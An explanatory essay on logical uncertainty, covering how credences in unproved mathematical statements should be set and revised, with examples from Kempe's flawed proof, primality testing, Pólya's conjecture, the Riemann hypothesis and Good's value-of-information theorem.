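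Some philosophers, including Alan Hájek, think that conditional credences are basic and do not need to be defined by a formula. An agent could then have a credence conditional on a statement whose own credence is 0. However, the usual axioms for basic conditional probabilities give every statement a probability of 1 given a contradiction, so "the test is slow" and "the test is fast" would both have a probability of 1 given the refuted hypothesis. Mathematicians manage without such credences. In a proof by contradiction, they assume something they expect to refute and derive consequences from it, and they only need to know that each step is valid.

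### When the proof is wrong

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any map. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

Suppose a mathematician read Kempe's proof in 1879 and adopted a credence of 1 in the theorem. If they updated by conditionalisation, nothing they learned later could lower it. Their credence that the theorem is false was 0, so their credence that it is false and that they would learn any particular thing was also 0. After reading Heawood's paper in 1890, they would have to agree that the proof had failed but stay certain of the theorem. Superconditioning has the same effect, because it removes cases and never brings them back.

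This mathematician was at least certain of something true, but a flawed proof can also make someone certain of a falsehood. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* describes the history of the Jacobian conjecture, which says when certain functions built from polynomials can be reversed. The well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner were among those who claimed proofs, all of which contained subtle errors. In 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to find a counterexample in more than two dimensions. Anyone whom a flawed proof had made certain of the general conjecture would have to reject the counterexample, even after checking it by hand.

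The knowledge-relative axioms never required Kempe's readers, or those who accepted Wiles's first proof, to be certain of the theorem in question, because they did not know it. But this does not help a reader who has wrongly become certain and wants to recover. Pettigrew's version has an even greater need for a way to recover, because in his sketch any reliable process can rule out possibilities, and a process that is usually right will sometimes rule out the truth.

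After reading Heawood, the mathematician could recover by returning to the weights they had before 1879 and updating them again on everything else they had learned since. This gives sensible results, but few people keep the records of their own reasoning that it requires: the old weights, the eleven years of evidence, and which conclusions depended on Kempe.

Another way is never to become certain of the theorem. The mathematician could conditionalise on "a journal has published a proof and nobody has found a mistake in it", which is an ordinary observation that leaves some room for error. Suppose their credence in the theorem starts at 0.8. If the theorem is true, they think there is a 0.09 chance that someone will publish a sound proof and a 0.01 chance that someone will publish a flawed one. If it is false, any published proof must be flawed, and they think there is a 0.005 chance that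 someone will publish one. When a proof appears, their credence rises to 0.08/0.081, or about 0.988. If someone then finds a mistake in it, their credence falls to 0.008/0.009, or about 0.889. This is still higher than 0.8 because, on these numbers, a flawed proof is more likely to be published if the theorem is true than if it is false.

Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence allows the same thing without a sentence about journals. On reading a proof, the mathematician raises their credence in the theorem to, say, 0.99. Their new credence in any other statement is then 0.99 times their old credence in it given the theorem, plus 0.01 times their old credence in it given that the theorem is false. This keeps the theorem open to revision. But one of these suppositions must be false, and if the theorem is true, the second is mathematically impossible. The rule therefore works only for agents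 who can have conditional credences like the computer scientist's about 3SUM.

David Hume described this gradual growth of confidence in *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739. He wrote that the rules of mathematics are certain, but the people who apply them make mistakes, so no mathematician fully trusts a new result at once. Their confidence grows each time they go over the proof and when their friends approve, and it is greatest when the whole learned world agrees. Kempe's proof was widely accepted and was still wrong. Mathematicians now have stronger checks. Claude verified the main 3SUM results in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, and *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared in the same month.

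Hume argued that this kind of doubt, if taken seriously, would leave people with no confidence in their reasoning. A person who doubts their reasoning should also doubt their estimate of how reliable it is, and then doubt that judgement too, and he thought each new doubt would lower their confidence further. This doesn't follow, because an estimate can be too low as well as too high. If someone puts the chance that a proof is correct at 0.99, but thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.98 or 1, the average is still 0.99, so they have no reason to lower their estimate.

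## What probability should an unproved statement get?

The mathematician who read Kempe's proof started with a credence of 0.8 in the four colour theorem. The knowledge-relative axioms would also have allowed 0.3, because they only require credences to be consistent with one another. Hacking described three situations where someone might need a credence in an unproved statement. They may know a method for answering the question but find it too much work, as with a distant digit of π. They may know of no method, as with many conjectures. Or the question may belong to a class that no single method can answer, such as whether a given computer program ever stops.

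### A digit nobody will calculate

The simplest argument about the googolth digit is based on symmetry. The digit has ten possible values and the person has no reason to favour any of them, so each should get a probability of 1/10 and "odd" should get 1/2. But "7" and "not 7" are also two possibilities, and treating those alike would give 7 a probability of 1/2.

Even with the right list of possibilities, a reasoner can go wrong by treating them as equally likely. The first digit of a large power of 2 has nine possible values, and someone who has never thought about it has no reason to favour any of them. But in the long run, about 30.1 per cent of the powers of 2 start with a 1 and only 4.6 per cent with a 9. Someone who writes out just the first ten powers, from 2 to 1,024, will find three that start with a 1 and none that start with a 9.

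Frequencies are a better guide. Computers have calculated trillions of digits of π, and each value makes up very nearly a tenth of them. Yuan also settles on 1/10, and the algorithm in *Logical Induction* (2016) eventually gives each value about 1/10. Yuan notes that in 2016 nobody had proved π to be normal in base 10, which would mean that every block of digits turns up as often in the long run as any other block of the same length. Even a proof wouldn't settle the matter, because normality is only about the long run, and changing the first googol digits of a normal number would leave it normal.

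A frequency also depends on the comparison class, which here is the set of digits we count. The digits of π in places 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 after the decimal point are 1, 5, 9 and 9. All four are odd, and a googol is a power of ten, so someone who looked only at these places would bet that the googolth digit is odd. (The digit in place 10,000 is 8.) Most people would rather rely on the trillions of known digits, because they don't expect the digits at powers of ten to differ from the rest. I think they are right, but that expectation is itself a credence about mathematics, and it doesn't follow from the axioms.

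With prime numbers, the classes have different, known frequencies. For a large number N that nobody has tested, Yuan suggests a credence of about 1/ln N that it is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. This follows from the prime number theorem, which approximates how common primes of a given size are. For a random number of 1,024 binary digits (just over 300 decimal digits), the credence is about 1/710. Learning that the number is odd narrows the class and doubles the credence to 1/355, and learning that it isn't divisible by 3 either raises it to 1/237. The narrowest class contains only the number itself, so its frequency of primes is 0 or 1, but we don't know which. The sensible rule is therefore to use the narrowest class whose frequency we know.

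### A number that passes a test

Cryptographers find primes of this size by picking odd numbers at random and running the randomised test, which a composite passes with a probability of at most 1/4. A composite passes five independent rounds with a probability of at most 1/1,024. But a number picked this way that has passed five rounds can still have a probability of up to about 26 per cent of being composite.

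Of 355,000 random odd numbers with 1,024 binary digits, about 1,000 are prime, and all of these pass the test. The other 354,000 are composite, and on average up to 346 of them pass. So up to 346 of the 1,346 numbers that pass are composite.

| Rounds passed | Chance that a composite passes them all (at most) | Chance that a number which passed is composite (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 98.9% |
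| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 26% |
| 10 | 1 in a million | 0.03% |
| 20 | 1 in a trillion | 3 in 10 billion |

These are upper bounds. Most composites fail far more often than three times in four, so the real chances are usually much lower.

The middle column is about the algorithm. Whether a particular number is prime isn't random, but in each round the algorithm picks a random number, called a base, to use in its calculation. The bound of 1/4 holds for every composite, however it was chosen, but only because the base is random. If the base were always 2, for example, the composite 2,047 (23 × 89) would pass every time.

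The last column also depends on how the number was chosen, because 1/355 assumes that someone picked it at random. If a stranger supplies the number, the bound of 1/4 still holds as long as the tester picks the bases, but 1/355 no longer applies, because the stranger may have deliberately multiplied two large primes together. The number's origin matters less with more rounds. Even someone who began with a credence of one in a billion that the number was prime should be almost certain of it after it passes 50 rounds.

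The mathematician Doron Zeilberger suggested that mathematics might come to accept "semi-rigorous" proofs, which establish a theorem only with some probability, when full proofs cost too much. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, models fair bets on unproved statements and comments that such proofs would be inherently subjective. In the primality test, the subjectivity comes from the starting credences, since everyone must accept the middle column but two people can start with different credences that the number is prime. They can make this difference negligible with a few more seconds of computing, but nobody has a test like that for most conjectures.

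### What checked cases show

Suppose someone conjectures that every whole number has a certain property, and anyone can check the numbers one at a time. How much should a trillion successful checks raise the conjecture's probability?

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for repeated trials gives a strange answer. It spreads credence evenly over every possible success rate, as the statistician did with θ. After n successes and no failures, the chance that the next m trials also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After a trillion successes, the next trillion cases have only about an even chance of all succeeding, and the chance that all of the infinitely many remaining cases succeed is 0. That chance was 0 even before the first trial, because an even spread gives no weight to a success rate of exactly 100 per cent.

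Checked cases can support the conjecture only if its starting credence is above 0. If p is the starting credence and q is the chance that all the checked cases would succeed even if the conjecture were false, then the new credence is p/(p + (1 − p)q). *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) shows that starting credences of this kind are possible for a whole rich language, and that some probabilities meet its criteria for learning and for confirming general statements.

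The final credence depends almost entirely on q, the probability that the search would miss a counterexample if there was one. Suppose two people start with a credence of 0.5, check every number of up to 13 digits (about ten trillion cases), and find no counterexample. The first thinks that the smallest counterexample, if there is one, is equally likely to have any number of digits from 1 to 100, so q is 0.87 and the credence rises only to about 0.53. The second is 99.9 per cent sure that the search would have found a counterexample if there was one, so q is 0.001 and the credence rises to about 0.999.

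Mathematicians have reason to be cautious about a statement that has held in every case checked. In 1919 Pólya conjectured that, up to any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors (counting repeats). This is true for every limit up to 906,150,256 and false for the next one. A standard formula for estimating how many primes there are below a given number gives too high an answer at every large number anyone has checked, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it gives too low an answer infinitely often.

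### Heuristics and analogies

Pierre de Fermat also generalized wrongly from checked cases. Fermat numbers have the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1, and the first five are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, all prime. Fermat believed the rest were prime too, but Leonhard Euler found that the sixth is divisible by 641.

A rough calculation, however, supports the conjecture that there are no more Fermat primes. If we treat a Fermat number like a random odd number of the same size, its chance of being prime is 2 divided by its natural logarithm. The logarithm doubles from each Fermat number to the next, so the chance halves. By 2016 mathematicians had shown that the sixth through the thirty-third are all composite. The chance for the thirty-fourth is about 1 in 3 billion, and the chances for it and all later ones add up to less than 1 in a billion. Yuan mentions a more careful argument of this kind by Kent Boklan and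 John Conway.

This reasoning again relies on a comparison class, and it can go wrong. If we apply it to all numbers of the form 2ᵐ + 1 with m ≥ 1, the chances of being prime shrink like 1/m and add up to infinity, so we should expect infinitely many primes. But 2ᵐ + 1 is always composite if m has an odd factor above 1. The remaining cases, where m is a power of 2, are the Fermat numbers, and for those the calculation predicts hardly any more primes. So a heuristic's reliability depends on the mathematics its user has already taken into account, and the user can't know what is missing.

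Testing a special case can give stronger evidence than a trillion routine checks. In a comment on Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield imagines someone who has worked out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off, and is 50 per cent sure of it. A friend points out that if the height is 0, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. Corfield assigns a credence of 0.1 to the formula being wrong but still right about the ring, so the new credence in the formula is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83. The test is strong evidence because a wrong formula would probably have failed it, whereas a false conjecture about all whole numbers might easily pass a trillion checks.

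Corfield also quotes the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, which says when a three-dimensional space is a sphere. Experts had no consensus about it until William Thurston made it part of a much broader conjecture and found evidence for that. They then came to believe both, although Thurston's evidence had no direct bearing on Poincaré's original question. Morgan called this paradoxical, but it follows from the rule about entailment. Anyone who knows that the broad conjecture entails the narrow one, and who raises their credence in the broad one to 0.9, must have a credence of at least 0.9 in the narrow one. (Grigori Perelman later proved both.)

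Pólya's rules for such reasoning also cover analogies. If A resembles B and A turns out to be true, B becomes more likely. Euler used an analogy when he treated sin x/x as if it were a polynomial and found that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6. The theorem that justifies this step came more than a century later. Pólya's rules give the direction in which a credence should move but not the amount, which is perhaps why Savage doubted that they could become a formal theory.

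### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was for 167 years the best-known conjecture without a method of proof. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed, equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, which he had found with Claude. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the next day that the statement and the proof were correct.

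Before that, people had to rely on evidence. Computers had checked more than 12 trillion zeros, and all of them fit the hypothesis. Littlewood, who knew better than most how misleading checked cases can be, wrote in 1962 that he believed the hypothesis was false. By 2026 few mathematicians agreed with him. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the conclusion surprised nobody, because mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true.

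The date of the proof did surprise people. Most of the recorded numbers are about when a proof would arrive, not whether the hypothesis is true, and a person could have been almost certain that it was true while also being almost certain that nobody would prove it that year. According to thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Thirty-five days before the announcement, the eminent mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050". But Matt Schwartz won $200 from the mathematician Daniel Litt by betting at even odds in December 2024 that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026.

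The same evidence can affect these two credences very differently. On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. The full hypothesis entails the weaker one, so a person who learns that the weaker one is true should divide their credence in the full hypothesis by their old credence in the weaker one. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in the full hypothesis and 0.95 in the weaker one would raise the first only to about 0.947. But the result was a good reason to expect a full proof sooner. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating calls it a "colossal shock" that he never expected to see in his lifetime.

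A third credence was about the proof itself. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that before the certification, James Maynard of Oxford put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 to 99 per cent. He was cautious because someone still had to confirm that the Lean code proved the intended hypothesis and not some other statement. Suppose a reader took his midpoint, 0.985, and would have kept a credence of 0.9 in the hypothesis if the proof had failed. Their overall credence in it would then have been 0.985 + 0.015 × 0.9, or 0.9985.

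The proof also affects the primality test. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that the test needs no randomness if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. In that case, a number n that passes with every base up to 2(ln n)² is certainly prime. Checking them all takes about a million rounds for a number of 1,024 binary digits. Michael Rabin introduced the random bases to avoid relying on an unproved assumption. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge's argument also proves the generalised form, so Miller's version now proves primality without an unproved assumption. Many other results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis are now theorems too, unlike those that assumed the 3SUM hypothesis.

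It is less clear what the knowledge-relative axioms now require. According to IBTimes Australia, Maynard has noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Readers who trust the certification know that the hypothesis is true, so Hacking's axioms require them to be certain of it. But they know it from people's reports of a computer check, which looks more like observation than reasoning. The LessWrong version covers only what a person knows a priori, so under it they may still have a little doubt.

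### Sentences that no proof will settle

Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it stops, but we can still investigate any one program. Either "say yes" or "say no" gives the right answer for that program, although we may not know which. Someone with a particular program is in much the same position as someone with a conjecture. They can run the program, compare it with similar ones or look for a proof that it never stops, but none of these is guaranteed to work.

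A single sentence that the accepted axioms neither prove nor refute is a harder case. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement that it is consistent is one such sentence. Under Hacking's rule, a ticket on this sentence never pays unless people agree to accept proofs from stronger axioms, such as those of set theory. A ticket against it would pay if somebody derived a contradiction, but its price would depend on how likely somebody was to find one, as with the googolth digit.

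The accuracy argument still applies, since it involves no payments, but it requires the sentence to have a truth value. Most mathematicians think sentences about whole numbers have one. They disagree about whether the continuum hypothesis does. It is about the sizes of infinite sets, and the usual axioms of set theory can't settle it either. Someone who thinks it has no truth value could still have a credence that mathematicians will one day adopt an axiom that decides it, but that credence would be about what mathematicians will do rather than about the hypothesis itself.

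The standard theory barely constrains credences in sentences about whole numbers. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) explains Gaifman's 1964 result that credences satisfying the standard axioms amount to a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways to complete the theory by giving every sentence a truth value. Some completions of Peano arithmetic include the false statement that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, so a logically omniscient person could give its consistency a credence of 0.3 or 0.001.

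Gaifman also proposed a condition that removes this freedom. The credence that every number has a property must be the limit, as n grows, of the credence that the first n numbers all have it. For example, Peano arithmetic is consistent if none of its derivations ends in a contradiction. Logicians can number these derivations, and Peano arithmetic can prove of each one that it doesn't end in a contradiction. The credence that none of the first n does is therefore 1 for every n, so the credence in consistency must also be 1.

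Mercier and colleagues prove that if a person is certain of all the theorems of Peano arithmetic and meets Gaifman's condition, they must give every true arithmetical sentence a credence of 1 and every false one a credence of 0. The proof starts with sentences that say some number has a property that can be checked by calculation. If such a sentence is true, Peano arithmetic proves it by exhibiting the number. If it is false, Peano arithmetic refutes each case, and Gaifman's condition sets the sentence's credence to the limit, which is 0. The same argument then works for sentences built from these, one layer of "every" or "some" at a time. The condition therefore rules out uncertainty about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. It doesn't help a bounded agent either, because the limit depends on infinitely many credences.

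Perhaps a program could approach these values gradually. *Non-axiomatic math reasoning with naive Bayes* suggests letting checked cases support simple general statements, which then support more complicated ones. According to the article, credences should then approach the truth about whole numbers without any proofs, though this doesn't extend to the continuum hypothesis, and no computable function could estimate how long it would take.

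No program can do this for all arithmetical sentences. MIRI's *New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a theorem that Will Sawin and Abram Demski had written up in 2013. It concerns a computable process whose credences settle down over time and satisfy some plausible coherence conditions. If its credence tends to 1 for every true statement of the form "every number has this checkable property", then it must end up with arbitrarily low credences in some true statements of the form "for every number x there is a number y that stands in some checkable relation to it". ("There are infinitely many primes" has this second form, since it says that for every number there is a larger prime.)

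One way to see why is to suppose that the process avoids those low credences:

1. Take a false statement of the form "for every x there is a suitable y". Some particular x has no suitable y. "Every y is unsuitable for this x" is then a true statement about a checkable property, so its credence tends to 1.
2. That statement contradicts the false one, so the credence in the false one tends to 0.
3. Suppose every true statement of this form ended up with a credence above, say, 0.01. Anyone could then watch the process and guess "true" whenever the current credence was above 0.005. For each statement, the guesses would eventually stop changing and be right.
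4. But "this program stops on every input" has this form, since it says that for every input there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped. Computability theory shows that no algorithm can eventually settle on the right answer for every program, even if it may change its mind as often as it likes.

The same argument works for any other level in place of 0.01. An agent that learns generalisations from their instances, as scientists do, must therefore be badly wrong about some truths of the more complicated kind. We can avoid the theorem by dropping the demand for a credence near 1 in every true generalisation, but then some statements that pass every check will never become nearly certain. Mercier and colleagues add a practical complaint that when a program reaches a credence only in the limit, no one can tell at any stage how far the current value is from that limit, or even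 whether it is too high or too low.

Credences in unsettled sentences may never converge if someone else chooses which proofs the agent sees. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* starts from the fact that learning "A implies B" lowers an agent's credence in A, unless the agent was already certain of that implication. Suppose an agent has a credence of 1/2 in A and in each of ten other statements, and treats them all as independent. A malicious teacher proves that A implies the first of the ten. This rules out one of four equally likely cases, and the credence in A falls to 1/3. After all ten proofs it is 1/1,025. The teacher can always find such proofs by picking theorems and not telling the agent that they are theorems, because every statement implies a theorem. Proofs that not-A implies other theorems would push the credence back up.

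The agent makes the same mistake as a Monty Hall contestant who ignores how the host chose the door. It updates on the theorem but not on the fact that the teacher chose to show it. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a remedy by Sam Eisenstat. The agent imagines somebody drawing sentences at random and skipping any that propositional logic shows to conflict with earlier ones. It treats the proofs it sees as the start of such a sequence. Every sentence has some fixed chance of being drawn next, so no series of proofs can push the credence in an unrefuted sentence below that chance, and the credences eventually converge. But this lower limit depends on the chances the agent assigned to the sentences at the start, which it has to choose before seeing any proofs.

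## Can the agent reason about its own thinking and its own knowledge?

The less a person has thought, the fewer limits the knowledge-relative axioms put on that person's credences. The repair therefore seems to excuse laziness, since a person could stop thinking to avoid breaking the axioms.

Pettigrew discusses this objection under the name "logical sloth". Following Hacking, he answers that a lazy person's credences may be acceptable even if their decision not to think isn't. People can choose whether to think, just as they can choose whether to look out of the window, so decision theory can assess both choices in the same way. His answer relies on a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967.

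### Good's theorem

According to the theorem, free information never lowers the expected utility that the agent assigns to a decision, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will lead to a better choice. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* gives the example of a race between two horses that seem equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, which is worth −50 cents on average, so the best choice is not to bet. Now suppose the agent can hear a free weather forecast, with rain and sunshine equally likely. One horse has a 3/4 chance of winning in the rain, and the other has a 3/4 chance in the sun. After either forecast, a bet on the favoured horse is worth 3/4 × $1 − 1/4 × $2, or 25 cents, so listening to the forecast is worth 25 cents.

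The general proof is short. Let E₁ to Eₙ be the possible results of an inquiry, and let U(a | Eₖ) be the expected utility of act a given the result Eₖ. Then

maxₐ Σₖ P(Eₖ) U(a | Eₖ) ≤ Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxₐ U(a | Eₖ).

The left side is the value of choosing now, when you must choose one act without knowing the result. The right side is the value of learning the result first and then choosing the best act for it. This value can't be smaller than the left side, because someone who has learned the result can still choose the act that looked best beforehand.

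Others saw this before Good. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s on which Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem, and also finds a form of it in Savage's 1954 book. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) adds a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson to these precursors.

The theorem depends on several assumptions, most of which Skyrms spells out:

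- The information costs nothing.
- Getting it does not change the facts or the options. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure.
- The agent uses a decision theory like Savage's, which separates acts from states of the world. The theorem fails in Jeffrey's theory, where an act can be attractive merely because it is a sign of good news.
- The agent is certain that it will conditionalise on the result and then choose the best act.

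None of these assumptions concerns where the information comes from. Good himself wrote about "dynamic" probabilities, which change through thought alone, and Skyrms proves a version of the theorem that covers them. It applies even to a sudden insight that the thinker could not have described in advance. The thinker only has to trust the process. For instance, if they suppose that thinking will bring their credence in a statement to 0.8, their present credence in it under that supposition must be 0.8. So nobody who trusts their own thinking can expect it to make them more confident of a statement on average.

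### When a calculation pays

The agent has to compare the cost of thinking with the expected gain. In Hacking's example of the man who bets on binary products, guessing is worth 80 cents and calculating is worth $2.40 before costs. (A prize of $2.40 for picking the right product out of three equally plausible ones would give these figures.) Calculating is therefore worth $1.60 more than guessing, before costs. Each inference costs him 25 cents, so calculating pays if it takes six inferences ($1.50) but not if it takes seven ($1.75).

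He may not know how many inferences he needs, though reasoning alone could settle that too. Suppose he thinks the answer will take either 3 or 11 inferences, with equal probability, and that an unfinished calculation gives no hint of the result. If he commits to finishing, he expects to pay for seven inferences and keep 65 cents, which is less than the 80 cents he expects from guessing. But he could plan to stop after three. Half the time he will have the answer, and otherwise he will guess, because eight more inferences would cost $2.00. This plan is worth 1/2 × $2.40 + 1/2 × $0.80 − $0.75, or 85 cents, so the calculation is worth starting only if he is prepared to stop after three inferences.

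Pettigrew's rule that people should reason about logic when the benefits outweigh the effort is based on this comparison. A similar theorem shows that free information never raises the expected inaccuracy of a person's credences, but weighing accuracy against effort requires deciding how much effort a given gain in accuracy is worth. The rule also gives Pettigrew a reason to treat logic and the weather differently for an ideal agent. An agent that can reason without effort should work out every logical truth that might matter, but observing the weather may still take effort.

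The rule is lenient towards overconfident people because it calculates the gain from their own credences. If the bettor has a credence of 0.99 in a wrong product, he expects to gain only 2.4 cents by calculating, so even one inference is too expensive.

Pettigrew's standard is also lenient towards people who have formed few opinions. Suppose someone has a credence of 1/2 in each of two mathematical statements, A and B, but no credences about how they are related. They can bet $1 at even odds for or against A, and could work out with little effort whether B is true. If they put all their weight on the cases where A and B are both true or both false, working out B would settle which way to bet and be worth $1. If they spread their weight evenly over all four cases, it would be worth nothing. Both sets of weights fit their credences. Pettigrew counts thinking as required only if it is worth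 the effort on every set of weights that fits, so this person never has to work out B, however little effort it takes, because they have no credences about how A and B are related.

Neth challenges the assumption that agents are certain they will conditionalise. Whether someone will do so is an empirical matter; for example, a stroke could prevent it. Even people who always conditionalise can be unsure that they will. In the horse race, suppose the bettor has a chance f of muddling the forecast and backing the wrong horse, which is worth −$1.25. Listening is then worth 0.25 − 1.5f dollars, so the bettor should refuse to hear a free forecast if f is above 1/6.

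Bounded agents who do long calculations are in this position all the time. They can partly allow for it by conditionalising on "my calculation gave 10001111" instead of on the product itself, but they can't be certain that they will handle that evidence correctly either.

### Deciding whether to think

Comparing the value of guessing with the value of calculating also takes thought and time. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, quotes a 1954 passage in which Savage considers treating calculation as an act that a person must decide on. Savage suspected that any formal attempt at this "leads to fruitless and endless regression".

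Hacking did not think the regress was paradoxical. He replied that people can take into account the cost of any number of levels of thinking, as long as they ignore the cost of the last decision. His example is a programmer who runs an approximate simulation because an exact calculation would take too long. Choosing between the two takes ten minutes with a pencil, while the computer runs for hours, and practical estimates of cost are only accurate to within one or two per cent.

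This works for the programmer. If the computer runs for ten hours, ten minutes adds less than two per cent. But it doesn't work for the binary bettor if deciding whether to calculate takes him as long as one inference. The decision then costs 25 cents, or about 16 per cent of the possible gain. If he decides to calculate and needs six inferences, he ends up with 65 cents, whereas guessing immediately would have been worth 80. Watson has only seconds before the bomb goes off, so he can't spend them deciding whether to read the note.

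Icard accepts Hacking's reply as far as it goes, but asks how anyone can know that the remaining losses are small enough to ignore. He uses the value of information to work out a case like the programmer's. A scientist has to tell the authorities whether the roads will be icy, and starts with a credence of 1/2 in ice. Predicting ice scores 15 if correct and −20 if not. Predicting no ice scores 10 if correct and −25 if not. An exact calculation takes 2.5 off the score and has a 0.6 chance of never finishing, but if it finishes, its answer is 90 per cent reliable. A simulation also takes 2.5 off the score, but it always gives an answer, which is 75 per cent reliable. The scientist can give up 1 point to find out in advance whether the exact calculation would finish.

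| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Predict ice immediately | −2.50 |
| Try the exact calculation, and predict ice if it fails | −0.40 |
| Run the simulation | 1.25 |
| Check first, then use the exact calculation if it would finish and the simulation if not | 2.35 |

Icard's totals for the last two plans are lower because of arithmetic errors, but checking first is still the best plan. Ordinary expected utility is enough to show that thinking about how to think is worthwhile here. However, the table doesn't account for the effort of drawing it up.

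Icard also simulated 100,000 random decision problems in which agents lost points for each random sample they took from a model before choosing. Some agents always took a fixed number of samples. Another first applied a crude rule that set the number according to how many points each sample would lose. It averaged 68.5 points, compared with 67.4 for the best of the others, even though Icard deducted the points for one extra sample to account for applying the rule. He deducted nothing for finding the rule, since he had supplied it himself.

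Whether the higher levels matter depends on how quickly their costs shrink. If deciding about a 25-cent inference costs 2.5 cents, deciding about that decision costs a quarter of a cent, and so on, then all the higher levels together add less than 3 cents. If each level costs as much as the one below, the total grows without limit. The axioms don't determine which case applies to a given agent.

Even when deliberating takes very little time or effort, the agent has to stop somewhere. Icard points out that three plausible claims can't all be true: that people can always consult decision theory about what to do, that consulting it is a form of deliberation, and that, according to the theory, it is sometimes better not to deliberate. He gives up the first. People can still use the theory to design agents, to assess past decisions and often to help make new ones, but they can't consult it every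 time to decide whether to consult it.

### A regress that stops

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, takes up Savage's question by treating the regress as a problem for the theorist, not the agent. In Lipman's example, someone can take either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a given 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. The person has all the information needed to determine whether the number is prime, but working it out is hard. Like Hacking, Lipman therefore lets them treat logically impossible states as possible. If their credence that the number is prime is 1/2, each option is worth $100. A free test would raise the expected payoff to $150, because they would get $200 if the number isn't prime and $100 if it is.

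But the person may not know how hard the test is, or whether their calculator can handle it. Lipman builds a series of models to allow for this. The first contains the two options and the person's uncertainty about them. The second adds methods for investigating that uncertainty, and any new uncertainty about those methods, such as how much effort they take. The third adds methods for investigating the new uncertainty, and so on. A complete model would contain every method the person could use to reduce their uncertainty, and all their uncertainty about those methods.

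The finite levels together are generally not enough for a complete model. The person could investigate a question from the first level, then one from the second, then one from the third, and so on forever. No finite level contains this procedure, because each level includes only investigations of the uncertainty below it. Lipman therefore continues the series beyond the finite levels, using the ordinal numbers, which let set theorists count past infinity, and proves that it eventually stops growing. The proof assumes a limit on how many kinds of uncertainty one computation can resolve, though this limit can be infinite.

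In the complete model, the person chooses the option that looks best to them, and Lipman argues that no other assumption about their choice makes sense. The infinite series is only the theorist's way of finding the right model, so nobody has to go through it in their head.

Lipman's proof answers part of Savage's question by showing that a theory can include every available way of thinking among a person's options without a vicious regress. It is less help to the person, because it doesn't construct the complete model and takes for granted how good each option looks before any thinking. Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so the person always has some uncertainty left. As with Hacking's programmer, the last decision rests on an impression the person has not examined. Someone to whom thinking never looks worthwhile will choose not to think, and nothing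 in Lipman's model implies that this is a mistake.

### Knowing what one knows

The restated axioms mention the agent's own knowledge, and people are often wrong about what they know. Suppose the binary bettor mistakenly gets 10001011, or 139, instead of 10001111, or 143. He thinks he knows the product is 139, so he thinks the second axiom requires him to be certain of it. It doesn't, because nobody can know something false.

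He may not have broken any axiom by becoming certain. The axioms forbid certainty in a falsehood only if the agent's knowledge counts against it. If he has no other relevant knowledge, his credences satisfy the axioms, even though he is wrong about the product and about what the axioms require. If he knows the intermediate sums that lead to 143, his certainty breaks the axioms, but he can't tell that it does.

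An agent can have more trouble satisfying the axioms when it overlooks something it knows than when it claims to know too much. If its credences fit everything it thinks it knows, and this includes everything it does know, they satisfy the axioms even if some of what it thinks it knows is false. But suppose an examinee who learned the decimals of π years ago writes down the correct seventh decimal and thinks it was a guess. The examiner gives full marks, so the examinee knows the answer in Hacking's sense of the word. If the examinee's credence in the answer is 0.3, it breaks the second axiom, although the examinee doesn't realize the axiom applies.

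Making the axioms apply only when the agent knows that it knows doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can be wrong about that too, and adding further levels doesn't help. The problem is less serious if the axioms are standards for assessing credences rather than instructions for forming them. An agent can satisfy the axioms without being able to check, just as a driver can keep to the speed limit with a broken speedometer. Pettigrew claims that nobody can rule out every world where a sentence is false without realising that they have done so. This is a stronger claim, since it assumes that people have this kind of self-knowledge.

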